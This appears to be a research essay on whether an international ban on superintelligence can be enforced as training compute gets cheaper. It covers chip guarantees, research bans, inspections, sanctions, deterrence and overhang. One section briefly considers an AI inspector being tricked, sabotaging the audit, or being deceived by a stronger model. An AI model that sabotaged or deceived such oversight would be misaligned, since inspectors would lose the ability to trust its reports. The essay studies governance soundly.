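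*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares several ways to build this, from new software on existing chips to custom hardware. The quicker options are less secure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years.

However, they designed it for large-scale AI and say it could govern only the most compute-intensive work. They expect determined people will always have some computing power without the protections. Using the design to limit home computers would therefore go beyond what they claim it can do.

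#### Old devices

Rules on new cards would not slow down cards already sold, such as an RTX 5090 from 2025. The next table repeats the earlier estimates for new cards and adds the date when a 2025 card would be enough for a year-long run. For illustration, the last column assumes that 10% of the remaining old cards fail each year.

| Pace of progress | A new card is enough after | A 2025 card is enough after | 2025 cards still working then |
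|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |
| Catch-up | 4.5 years | 5 years | 59% |
| Slowed by a ban | 32 years | 37 years | 2% |

Putting perfect protections in every new card would thus add only three years at the historical pace, unless governments also collected the old cards. If a ban slowed progress, most old cards would fail before they became dangerous, so the plan depends on research restrictions working first. But if even 2% of several million cards still worked, that would leave tens of thousands, and owners would have a reason to look after cards with no restrictions. Governments could buy the old cards back, as some have done with guns, but they would have no complete list of owners.

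#### Open designs

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be open source, because neither China nor the United States would trust a secret design from the other. Publishing the design would let anyone check the processor for hidden functions. They point to existing open designs for security chips that developers could build on.

Other open designs would work against the plan. Anyone can use RISC-V, a free standard for processors, to design a chip with no guarantee processor in it. The designer would still need a factory, and governments could require factories to refuse such orders. That is practical only until the compute requirement falls enough for older factories to make adequate chips.

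#### States that refuse

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with chip factories could leave the agreement gradually by making chips without the protections. Their simple game-theoretic model suggests that an agreement would be stable under three conditions. Other states would have to detect cheating quickly enough that a cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the race. The participants would have to believe that uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. And they must not regard victory as vastly better than the existing balance of power.

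These conditions assume a race between states that use many chips, which gives others a chance to notice. If a single home computer were enough to build superintelligence, a state could leave the agreement without building anything visible, and its citizens could break the rules without the state knowing. A country that never joined could also sell unrestricted graphics cards to the rest of the world, and customs officers would have to find them among millions of ordinary electronic goods.

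Ansari argues that imperfect protections are enough if they make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave traces that inspectors can find when a state tampers with its own chips. Even a powerful state could not afford to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. This argument is persuasive for data centres, but someone who needs only one card has to defeat the protections only once, and nobody will inspect a card in a private house.

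#### Recognising dangerous training

Chips can count their own operations, and H100s already contain counters that do this, but choosing a limit is difficult. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an RTX 5090 could train AI models continuously for more than three years before its owner needed approval.

The limit would have to fall as the compute needed to train a superintelligence fell. Suppose a year of full-speed work on one card became just enough, and governments wanted the hundredfold safety margin used earlier. Each card could then do about 88 hours of full-speed work a year, which somebody who plays demanding games for two hours a day would use up in less than two months. Ansari cites a similar concern in earlier work, that limits low enough to block small dangerous systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

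It would be hard for a chip to exempt games and count only training, because modern games already use the card's AI circuits to sharpen images, and most of the computation in reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use of a model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that hardware can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only when the computations differ. Their example is a program that searches for security flaws, which performs the same computation whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

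Training might be easier to detect than that example, because it has to change a model's weights, and a chip might be able to detect the repeated changes. But such a test would be designed for today's methods. Byrnes expects the method that leads to superintelligence to work differently from language models. If so, a chip sold in 2030 would have to detect a method that nobody had invented when the chip was designed. Regular updates to the chip could add a new method to the list once researchers understood it, but only if they learned of it before someone used it at home.

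## What could be enforced once compute limits no longer suffice

If a training run small enough for a spare bedroom could produce a superintelligence, inspectors could no longer prevent that by monitoring hardware. Whatever the size of the run, governments could still try to keep people from learning how to build one, keep powerful models out of their hands, or punish attempts so severely that few would risk one. But some of these measures help only if governments adopt them long before compute limits fail, because nobody can take back a published algorithm or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

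### What a research ban would cover

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

1. Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or sharply cut the compute needed to build it.
2. Methods for training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the training thresholds.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
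4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three mainly protect the inspections, for example by keeping chips from becoming easier to hide.

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which scientists could do under monitoring, and prohibited work. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited work. The drafters made the list long because research is easy to split between countries. A company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three states would then be responsible.

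The draft exempts AI for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots built for one task, as long as the work does not advance general abilities. This exemption is easier to apply to products than to methods. If a team learns to train a tumour-detecting model with a tenth of the compute, the same method may also reduce the compute needed to train language models, and the team might not know until someone tried it. States would therefore need a secure way for scientists to report such discoveries.

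MIRI has conceded, in a post about secret projects, that it does not yet have a good working definition of restricted research. Without one, honest scientists could not be sure what the law allowed. The restrictions could also expand, because Scher and colleagues want the option of adding brain-inspired AI, or consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if either became a threat. Adding them would extend the rules beyond AI companies to neuroscientists and designers of gaming graphics cards.

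### How many people it would affect

The claim that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills depends on where the line falls. Scher and colleagues give a range of estimates:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model | under 150 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
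| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from counting the 2,708 contributors that six companies named in their model announcements and papers, and allowing for companies that publish no such list.

According to a guess in MIRI's post, algorithms would improve at about a third of their present pace if the 500 best researchers stopped. If the compute needed for a given capability now falls sixfold each year, it would then fall about 1.8-fold. Scher informally expects criminal penalties to cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave.

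Both guesses are for a field in which progress depends on rare expertise. Part of that expertise is knowing how to train a model on thousands of chips, which nobody would need for a run on one gaming card. As the compute requirement falls, the group that matters probably grows from the sizes in the top rows of the table towards those in the bottom rows. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people, but doing the same with several million would amount to general surveillance.

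### Checking that the research has stopped

Scher's catalogue lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five apply to declared chips. Only eight target covert projects, which are the main worry once training needs little hardware. The remaining three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

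Declared companies would be the easiest to check. MIRI imagines OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products from existing models, with American and Chinese auditors on site to confirm it. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further with "Whole-Lab Inspection", which would give inspectors from both countries read-only access to a company's messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Companies already run the monitoring systems this would need. According to the article, such inspectors should be able to verify quite specific rules, including a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. Scher would also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no prohibited work was under way, so that cheating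 would require persuading several people to lie.

The treaty's list of approved methods would apply to training runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would start with every major method already known, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. The list would stop a secret project from testing new ideas at scale on monitored chips. But about two-thirds of the improvements in Barnett's 2025 study needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments, so their inventors would not have had to show anyone their code. MIRI suggests that the list could eventually cover all use of declared chips.

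Outside declared companies, inspectors would have to rely on questioning and monitoring people. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could monitor where researchers work and interview them, with someone from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The version of Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. Polygraphs would be a weak supplement. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of 5,000 honest researchers, 250 innocent people would come under suspicion. Scher would use the results only as a reason to investigate further, since scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening.

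The draft treaty would protect anyone who reported a violation, including suppliers and contractors, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbade reporting. It omits rewards because states might see them as paying citizens to betray their country, but Scher now presents American rewards for reporting financial fraud as a direct model. Some violators might also reveal themselves by publishing, if they continued the research out of conviction. Inspectors could search the scientific literature for signs of such research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does for nuclear work.

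### What nuclear secrecy shows

Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Under a 1951 law, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions, and over the decades they have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Until 1996, the United States also controlled cryptography as a military export. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a similar rule for AI, under which researchers would need an export licence to publish certain results.

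Courts have never settled whether the 1946 rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The article's well-informed writer had worked out the idea despite the strict secrecy around nuclear weapons physics.

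That failure did little to spread the bomb, because a bomb-maker also needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Secrecy delayed people who would have been short of material anyway. While compute remained scarce, a ban on AI research would likewise delay people who would have been short of compute anyway. Once a gaming card was enough to build superintelligence, only the knowledge of how to do it would be left to protect.

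Two other precedents relied on cooperation. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. From 1994 an international centre helped to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. If only a few thousand people mattered, paying them to work on something else would cost little compared with an AI data centre. Payment would not deter people from joining a secret project they believed in.

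### Published ideas and artificial researchers

A research ban cannot undo the publication of important ideas, but it does not have to if today's published methods need far more compute than any evader could get. At the illustrative requirement of 10^28 FLOP, gaming cards would take centuries to become powerful enough through better hardware alone, at the slow rate of improvement assumed under a ban. The danger is that undiscovered ideas could greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues expect many such ideas to exist, since people learn from far less data than AI models do.

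Researchers can also move. One reader of MIRI's post asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring them. MIRI's author replied that governments would try to deny the cartel chips, that few people have the know-how, and that most of those people would face strong pressure from their peers to refuse. Denying chips would no longer work once ordinary hardware was enough, and the shortage of know-how would be less of an obstacle as more people learned the skills.

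Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect, which would make a law aimed at people much less effective. Scher thinks inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI closely than to monitoring a person. That helps only with systems that inspectors can reach. The Institute for Progress finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but considers it much less clear how much such automation would speed up AI development.

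### Controlling models that already exist

A government that cannot stop small training runs can still try to control the strong models that would make those runs easier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready each measure is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype.

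| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Offering a model only as a service to selected users | high |
| Restricting the release of weights | high |
| Writing a ban on AI research into a model's instructions | high |
| Protecting weights from theft | medium |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | low |
| Models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous uses | low |

The ratings are high for measures that apply before a model leaves its developer and low for those that would still work afterwards. While a company runs a model, the model may follow an instruction not to do AI research, but someone who has the weights could probably train it to ignore that instruction.

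Governments have already restricted access to some AI models. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer access in tiers, according to Fortune (2026). These restrictions were possible because users reached the models through the companies' own computers.

No authority can do the same to a model with public weights. The best open models trail the frontier by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at about three months. If a company trained a dangerous model and open developers kept up their pace, governments would have only a few months before anyone could download an equivalent.

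Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 is nowhere near a superintelligence, but it is already public and will stay available whatever any treaty requires.

A model can become more dangerous even if its weights don't change, because users sometimes find new ways of prompting it that make it perform much better. Under a ban, the technical body would have to keep testing old models as well as new ones.

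Limits on running models would depend on knowing what people use them for. AI companies already check users' requests for signs of attempts to make biological weapons, although it is unclear how much they miss. Inspectors at declared sites could extend those checks to AI research. They could not see what people ran on their own machines, so this measure would work only if the weights of dangerous models never got out.

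### Data, money and suppliers

Better training data accounts for much of recent progress, so Scher would also have inspectors check the data used on declared chips for prohibited improvements. But data sets are as easy to copy as weights, and a small developer could produce new ones by asking a permitted chatbot millions of questions. The companies that run those chatbots could look for such use and block it.

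Intelligence agencies could look through payments for signs of suspicious hiring or chip rentals. This works best against expensive projects, and falling chip prices would eventually make the payments too small to notice.

Specialist suppliers are a stronger point of control. Chip designers depend on software from three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens) and on technical files that each factory provides for its own process. Scher suggests that the software companies could refuse to serve prohibited designs and that factories could check what they were asked to make. This would slow hardware improvement for as long as new designs needed advanced tools, but it would not affect cards already in people's homes.

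Treaty members can also use suppliers to influence countries that refuse to join. MIRI argues in another post that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter and detect most attempts to build superintelligence elsewhere. That influence would shrink as the compute requirement fell, because a country that needed only a few hundred old chips would not need the coalition's permission.

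### Testing for unexplained gains

Inspectors could also look at what models can do instead of how they were trained. Article XIII of the draft treaty would let the technical body test any model trained within the legal limits, partly to learn whether those limits were still low enough. Scher adds that testers could also look for gains in capability that the declared training cannot explain.

The relationship that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and compute shows how such a test could work. If inspectors know a model's training compute F and the quality b of the approved methods, they can predict its capability and compare the prediction with its actual score C:

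unexplained gain = C − (k × log F + b)

hidden saving in compute = e^(unexplained gain ÷ k)

With the average value of k that Ho and colleagues found, a score 0.3 above the prediction would imply that someone had cut the compute needed about sixfold. Because k is uncertain, the actual reduction could be anywhere from 4× to 20×. Better data or tuning for the test could also raise a score, so a high score would be a reason to examine the code and interview the team.

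With this method, inspectors do not have to know in advance what kind of discovery they are looking for, but they can test only the models they are given. A company could submit an ordinary model and withhold a better one, and a secret project would submit nothing.

Some people have therefore proposed that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as an evader might have, to find out what a secret project could achieve. MIRI's post is ambivalent, comparing the idea to companies hiring hackers to test their own security but warning that it could also mean chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". The post's guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. A run requiring 10^28 FLOP would take about 32 years on the lower number of chips and about 8 months on the higher, so a shadow project at the upper end could itself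 build what the treaty forbids. Its discoveries could also leak.

### Sanctions and force

If a state or group broke the rules openly, members could respond under Article XII of the draft treaty, starting with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the facility involved. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and they could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government.

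Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also acknowledge the failure to stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Under their draft, a state could leave only after giving twelve months' notice and handing over or disabling its AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A stricter option would be kill switches that let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips.

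A member could attack without asking permission, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. But the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself, because the Council decides by consensus. Under the draft, members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

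In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats of sabotage without a comprehensive treaty. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one power came close to building a dominant AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or missiles. Each side would hold back because it knew this.

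MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but argues that the MAIM proposal fails most of the usual conditions for deterrence.

| Condition | MIRI's objection |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line | the suggested line, fully automated AI research, may come too late to leave time for a response |
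| Rivals can see when someone crosses it | abilities improve in general ways, and often after training, which is hard to follow from abroad |
| Everyone knows where the line is | progress is gradual, so no single step clearly crosses it |
| The attacker is able to carry out the threat | sabotage would delay a project without stopping it |
| The attacker is willing to | open strikes could start a war |
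| The threat outweighs the prize | a delay is a small cost beside possible world dominance |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | fear or ambition could lead governments to take unusual risks |

Some evidence supports the objection about ability. Developers save copies of a model during training and could return to the last good one. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's author took part in, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which rivals can see.

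Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the arguments for and against the deterrence proposal. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of a deterrence regime that slows AI by at least six months. He thinks unclear red lines are less of a problem than critics suggest. For example, Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and the uncertainty still deters it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also defends the proposal against its critics.

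Threatening to sabotage AI projects conflicts with securing model weights. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to watch and damage the project. Few companies could aim for that balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage them, which would be dangerously unstable.

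This approach also needs a target, so it could work while superintelligence required a few enormous data centres. A project spread over many small sites, or hidden in one building, would be much harder to find and destroy. MIRI expects worried leaders to tell other states to prove that they are not building superintelligence or lose their AI infrastructure. If home computers were enough, no government could prove that its citizens were not building it, and the infrastructure at risk would be every computer in the country.

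### Using permitted AI as an inspector

Some of this checking is too much work for human inspectors. Scher suggests having an AI read all the code, experiment records and research documents at high-risk organisations and report only suspected violations, so that foreign inspectors never see a company's secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs.

To trust the reviewer, both sides would need proof that it had read the right code every time, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not itself sabotaging the check. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of automated auditors as low. Part of the solution may be a data centre that both countries have verified and that can process confidential material without revealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes this as achievable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

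A ban would also leave the inspectors' AI near the level at which development stopped, while a secret project might go beyond it. The inspectors' AI could still recognise code that was not on the approved list, but it might not understand a new method, or a stronger model might deceive it. If the same tools were used outside declared companies, they could read the messages of millions of people, and governments would be tempted to use them for purposes other than enforcing the ban.

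### What has to start early

The measures differ a good deal in how they age as compute gets cheaper.

| Measure | Effect of cheaper compute | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting research on algorithms | more people and AI systems can do it in secret | before or with the compute limit |
| Restricting open releases and securing weights | a leaked model can do more on any given hardware | before anyone trains a dangerous model |
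| Control of chip design and factories | weakens as older chips become good enough | with the compute limit |
| Auditors and approved methods | hold at declared sites, miss more of the work | with the compute limit |
| Tests for unexplained gains | hold at declared sites | baseline tests at the start, regular tests later |
| Interviews and tracking of researchers | more people to cover | a few hundred at first, others if needed |
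| Rewards for informants | fewer insiders in each project | early, because they cost little |
| Sanctions | keep working against states, less against individuals | when someone breaks the rules |
| Sabotage and air strikes | lose their targets | last, but prepared in advance |
| AI inspectors | more to read, in more places | development now, use when reliable |

Research restrictions are the most urgent because they slow the decline in the compute needed for a given capability, which weakens nearly everything else in the table. If that compute falls 6× a year without restrictions and 1.5× a year with them, one year of delay would use up as much of the safety margin as 4.4 years under the restrictions, and no later law could recover it. Limits on open releases are urgent for a similar reason, though only for models that are, or could soon become, dangerous.

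Governments can delay punishment until there is someone to punish, and can expand interviews as the group of capable people grows. They could start with steps that bind nobody, as in MIRI's staged plan, where the United States and China would first track AI research at home and share limited information, then agree on restrictions later. But tracking research would not slow it, and negotiators would still need a definition of restricted research, which MIRI has not been able to write.

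## What erosion implies for a permanent ban

Erosion is a bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a temporary limit. A compute limit that held for 20 years would be a success if the world needed only 10, but a permanent ban has no date after which failure stops mattering.

Some people who accept that compute limits weaken over time think they can only delay superintelligence. Others think a ban could last if states also stopped research and chip production, or that states could use the delay to build better enforcement. Some critics argue that a limit that eventually fails is worse than none, because AI would advance suddenly when it ends.

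### What a pause needs

A pause has to last until the world meets the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues suggest several. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Experts would have to agree that the methods work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project would have to develop the superintelligence. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

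None of these conditions has a known date, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the most capable model starts out about 57 times as dangerous as regulators allow, where the limit is close to a 1% chance of catastrophe per month. If developers used all their compute for safety research, they would halve the danger every 2.9 months and need at least 17 months to reach the limit. They would need about 14 years if safety research were a tenth as productive, and about 140 years if it were a hundredth as productive. Gan based the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements.

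If the world never meets the exit conditions, a pause becomes a permanent ban. MIRI's draft treaty has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, but its drafters admit that lasting as long as necessary "may not be practical". They expect that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a hidden project succeeds despite the agreement and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

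Giving a ban no end date also doesn't guarantee that it will last. The United States and the Soviet Union set no end date for their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

### The chance of lasting

Suppose there is a chance p each year that someone breaks the ban and builds a superintelligence. Then:

chance that the ban survives n years = (1 − p)^n

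| Yearly chance of a breach | Survives 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 1% at first, doubling every 10 years | 87% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every 10 years | 93% | 89% | 86% | 86% |

A ban with a 1% risk of failing each year would probably end within a century, though the same risk looks small for a ten-year pause. At any constant yearly risk, the chance that a ban survives eventually falls to almost zero. A ban can last indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking, quickly enough that the risks of all future years add up to a small total. Erosion raises the yearly risk, and enforcement that only kept pace with erosion would hold it constant, which is not enough for a permanent ban.

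Nobody knows the real yearly risk that a ban would fail, but nuclear weapons are one comparison. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, which is about one new nuclear state every 19 years, or 5% a year. Most people still consider the treaty useful because it kept the number of nuclear states low. But a single breach would defeat a ban on superintelligence, and if the risk of one were 5% a year, the ban would have an 8% chance of lasting 50 years.

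Some rules become more secure with age. Within a few decades, American states abandon about 60% of the policies that voters narrowly approve in referendums, but most of the rest seem to survive for a century. However, those policies don't usually become harder to enforce every year.

### Buying ten or twenty years

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thinks a compute limit can only buy time. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that MIRI's kind of agreement "isn't the type of thing that works for 50 years". He thinks it might hold back the frontier for 10 or 20 years, and considers it very unlikely that anyone could prevent superintelligence forever. Because the human brain uses so little power, he expects researchers to find far more efficient methods. Some of those discoveries might take only theory or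 a little compute, which would make them very hard for inspectors to notice. He imagines somebody making one with a few powerful desktop computers and two or three brilliant ideas.

Bourgon thinks it is probably easier today to stop someone from building a very large data centre than to stop them from enriching uranium, because uranium can be dug out of the ground while very few companies can make advanced chips. This advantage would disappear once a small cluster was enough to build superintelligence.

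The arithmetic supports Bourgon's view that no limit would last forever, unless the yearly risk of failure kept falling, but it doesn't show how many years a limit would last. A ban with a yearly risk of 0.1% would also only delay superintelligence, but probably for more than a century. Bourgon's estimate therefore depends on how fast the risk grows, which depends on whether governments can stop the research he expects to defeat them. If superintelligence always needed more compute than any hidden site could supply, the erosion would stop on its own.

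### Stopping research and chip production

Some supporters of a ban think it could last if governments stopped research and chip production as well as training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) helps show why. It models how long an agreement to pause would remain worthwhile for two rival countries.

Each country could secretly resume development, so each has to monitor the other and be able to respond in time. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other. If it cheated while the leader stayed paused, it would have less and less to copy as the gap closed, so catching up would take 12 months and the leader would have that long to respond.

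The window shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example. After two years, the cheater would catch up in 5.7 months. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement. Gan puts that point at a window of 6.9 months.

| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation is worthwhile until |
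|---|---|
| Starting case | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research at the same rate | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never is |

Even the longest of these periods is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, and they depend on assumptions about what each country values. In his equations, the window shrinks because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also stopped that growth, the window would stay at 12 months and the agreement would not expire.

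His equations leave out better algorithms discovered during the pause, because they make research productivity depend only on how capable the frozen models are. A freeze on chips would therefore have the effect the model implies only if research were frozen too. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that, with research stopped and hardware improving 6% a year, it would take about 170 years before 16 of the newest AI chips were enough to build superintelligence.

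A freeze could also make a ban safer over time. Students would avoid a forbidden field, and people who knew how to train frontier models would retire. This would lower the risk of the ban failing in any given year, and that risk has to keep falling for a ban to be permanent.

A research freeze would slow steady improvements more reliably than it would prevent a single unexpected discovery. If each year brought a 0.5% chance that somebody found and used a much more efficient method, the ban would have only a 61% chance of lasting a century. Governments would also have to keep enforcing the freeze all that time, long after the people who remembered the reason for it had died.

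### Improving enforcement faster than it erodes

Supporters of a temporary limit often say that governments could use the time to develop better enforcement. Whether this could make a ban permanent depends on three quantities:

yearly chance of a breach ≈ N × a × m

Here N is the number of people or groups with enough hardware, a is the chance that one of them tries to build a superintelligence in a given year, and m is the chance that an attempt gets past the authorities. The formula works as long as the result is small. Erosion raises N, so a × m has to fall faster than N rises.

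Bourgon hopes to lower both a and m. To lower m, he would build checks into the chips themselves, and he thinks the main remaining difficulty is making them tamper-resistant. To lower a, he relies partly on taboo. Tens of thousands of people could edit the genes of human embryos on their own, but very few do, because other scientists would shun them and they would lose their funding. He admits that it still happens occasionally. A taboo that is occasionally broken can work well for gene editing but still fail for superintelligence.

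The next table shows how much enforcement would have to improve as the ban reached smaller hardware. It uses the earlier counts of data centres and of computers with an Nvidia RTX card as a rough guide to N.

| Smallest hardware that is enough | Number of sites or owners | Chance of a breach per owner that keeps the total at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-megawatt data centre | up to 1,325 | 1 in 130,000 |
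| A 100-kilowatt data centre | up to 30,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| One gaming card | over 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The permitted chance per owner falls about 75,000-fold from the first row to the last. At the pace of progress that Rahman expects under MIRI's treaty, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would become enough to build superintelligence after about 8.5 years, and a gaming card after 32. Enforcement would have to become about 1.6 times as effective each year between those two points. At the historical pace, it would have to become four times as effective each year for eight years. Those improvements would only keep the yearly risk at 1%, and at that level of risk a ban is more likely than not to fail within a century.

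The table overstates the problem, because most owners of gaming cards couldn't train a superintelligence even with the instructions. But if one owner in a thousand could, that would still be 100,000 owners, about 75 times the number of sites in the first row.

Lowering the thresholds also makes the ban more expensive. With a limit of 10 megawatts, governments would deal mainly with large companies that have lawyers and can absorb the cost, but with a limit of one gaming card they would deal with households, most of which would get nothing in return for the inconvenience. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring can exceed what one country gains, so an agreement can fail before anyone is able to break it.

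Each reduction also gives the parties another chance to disagree. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any lower threshold would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. At Rahman's pace, the parties would have to halve the limits about 12 times between the first reduction and the year when a gaming card was enough. If each halving had a 95% chance of approval, the chance that all 12 passed would be 54%.

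The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s show what parties do when a limit becomes inconvenient. American designers improved ships' performance within the weight limits, and Britain used a loophole. Italy misreported how heavy its ships were, and Japan left the treaty.

### Overhang

Overhang is capability that developers could reach quickly once a limit ended, because hardware and algorithms had improved while it held. Some people oppose temporary limits for this reason. Their argument has four premises:

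1. Chips, algorithms or both keep improving during the limit.
2. The limit ends suddenly, because governments lift it all at once or somebody evades it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated improvements into more capable AI.
4. The jump does more harm than the delay did good.

The fourth premise reflects a common view among safety researchers that time is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when they can study systems similar to the dangerous ones. A sudden jump would leave everyone little time at that stage. A limit could also let weaker rivals catch up while the leading developers waited at the cap, so more companies would be racing when it ended.

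Gan's equations give a sense of how large the jump could be. They describe a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the programming behind AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. A year's pause at the start would let compute quadruple, so a developer could then repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it used half anyway, it would go faster:

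| Pause at the start of the takeoff period | Length of takeoff if compute kept growing | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 3.6 years |

On these assumptions, a five-year pause would delay the strongest AI by 3.6 years but compress the most dangerous period into about a month. This is the most persuasive version of the overhang argument, but it assumes that developers could use a thousand times as much compute as soon as the pause ended. That is doubtful, because a training run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the same team had completed one of 10^27 first.

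#### Past examples

If overhang is common, it should have happened with other technologies. In 2023 a researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend. No case fit this pattern well.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after a pause. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963. Then drivers started using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, and the record rose very quickly for two years. But it never quite caught up with the trend, and the rapid growth soon stopped.

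The bandwidth of optical cables did pause and then jump back to its trend, but the cause was technical, since the next generation needed three design changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper, though the researcher could not find good data on production costs.

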